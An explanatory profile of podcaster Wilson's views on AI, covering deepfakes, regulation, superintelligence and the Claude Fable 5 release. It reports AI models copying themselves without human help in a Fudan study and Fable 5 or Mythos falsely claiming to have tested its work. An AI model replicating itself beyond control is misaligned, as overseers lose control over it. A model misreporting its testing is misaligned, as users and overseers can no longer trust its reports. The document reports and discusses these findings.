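Wilson has also voiced some worries beyond employment. When the BIZ/DEV host asked in May 2023 whether anything about AI scared him, he first mentioned how fast it was developing and later raised misinformation. He said a convincing fake photograph had once taken a skilled designer hours, but now anyone could make one after a ten-minute tutorial. His 2025 predictions also included deepfakes, and the December review cited fraudsters who impersonate chief executives and an impostor who used AI to pose as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio when contacting foreign officials.

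Wilson mostly considers regulation in terms of competition. In the January 2025 episode on politics and rules, he predicted that countries with very strict AI laws would see companies leave or earn less, and would lose some of their global standing. He compared businesses in those countries to an early racing car competing against a modern one. He noted that modern racing cars are also much safer, but racing authorities' rules produced some of that safety, which weakens his comparison. He expected governments to tighten regulation because talk of AGI and superintelligence would make people worry about their jobs. He did not mention that people might also worry about controlling such systems.

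His emphasis had shifted since 2023, when he told EisnerAmper that other countries had put up safeguards and the United States had not. He concluded then that American workers had to learn generative AI because the law would not protect them from it. He did not propose any policy changes.

In the December 2025 review, Wilson graded his prediction of tighter regulation outside the United States as correct, saying the European Union's AI Act was "fully enforced with huge fines". That was premature by his own account, since he had said in January that the rest of the law would take effect in about a year and a half, or mid-2026.

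Wilson devoted a 2024 episode to superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities. According to the notes in Everyday AI's podcast listing, he discussed Altman's suggestion that it might be a few thousand days away and invited listeners to describe the utopias or dystopias they expected. The notes do not include his own answer. His newsletter has covered loss of control over AI as news. The January 2025 issue that predicted AGI also reported a Fudan University study in which AI models copied themselves without human help in 50% to 90% of trials, and relayed the researchers' call for international safety rules. The issue's section on AGI did not discuss loss of control.

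His own view of extinction or loss of control is therefore unclear. He did not bring up either in the EisnerAmper or Partnering Leadership interviews. When EisnerAmper's host asked how AI would change "work or life" over the next five to ten years, he answered almost entirely about work. He did say that even the people building AI were unsure what the world would look like in two to five years, and he saw this as a reason to start using it quickly.

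In June 2026 Anthropic, the company behind Claude, warned that AI might soon design and build its own successors with little human help. According to Scientific American, it said it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The headline of Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, described this as a call for a global pause, which is stronger than asking for the option. Wilson discussed the warning on his show that month.

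Days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Everyday AI's newsletter introduced it as the best model in the world and "potentially one of the most dangerous", but the dangers it went on to list were mainly ones for employers:

- Access through ordinary subscriptions might end after 22 June, leaving companies to pay by use.
- Anthropic restricted what customers could do with the model.
- It could pass requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model to the weaker Opus 4.8 without telling the user.
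- It kept prompts and answers for 30 days, and its staff might read flagged conversations.

The third complaint was already out of date, because the news section of the same issue reported that Anthropic had agreed to tell users about such switches. The newsletter cites "the transcript" of the episode as a source, so someone else, or an AI tool, may have written this summary from Wilson's recording.

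The issue reported that in 16 of 886 real uses audited by Anthropic, or just under 2%, Fable 5 or its sister model Mythos falsely claimed to have tested its work. A safety researcher would want to know why a model makes such claims and whether more capable ones will hide them better. The newsletter turned the finding into an office rule: "Fable 5 can assist, but it doesn't certify." It advised companies to sort their work into green (public and low-risk), yellow (internal and needing review) and red (including legal, medical and confidential material).

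An employer's interests can conflict with public safety over data retention. Anthropic kept the data to catch people who spread an attack over hundreds of requests, each of which might look harmless, according to Trusted Intelligence's *Fable 5, why retention is the new normal*. For a law firm or hospital, the same policy meant that an outside company held its confidential material for a month. The newsletter warned employers about this risk to their confidential material but didn't mention why Anthropic kept the data.

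Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June after the US government intervened, and restored it on 1 July with the 30-day rule still in place, according to *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026). Wilson covered the withdrawal in Everyday AI's *Fable 5 Drama Updates*. The notes include the questions of whether Anthropic had invited "heavy-handed" regulation and what it would mean for a listener's company, but do not give his answer. His July episode, *Fable 5 is (kinda) Back, OpenAI Might Give Gov Equity*, covered the model's return, changes to data retention for business customers and voluntary US standards for AI models. Anthropic later retreated from the retention policy when it released Fable 5.1. Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, attributed this to Anthropic's need for revenue and strong competition from OpenAI.
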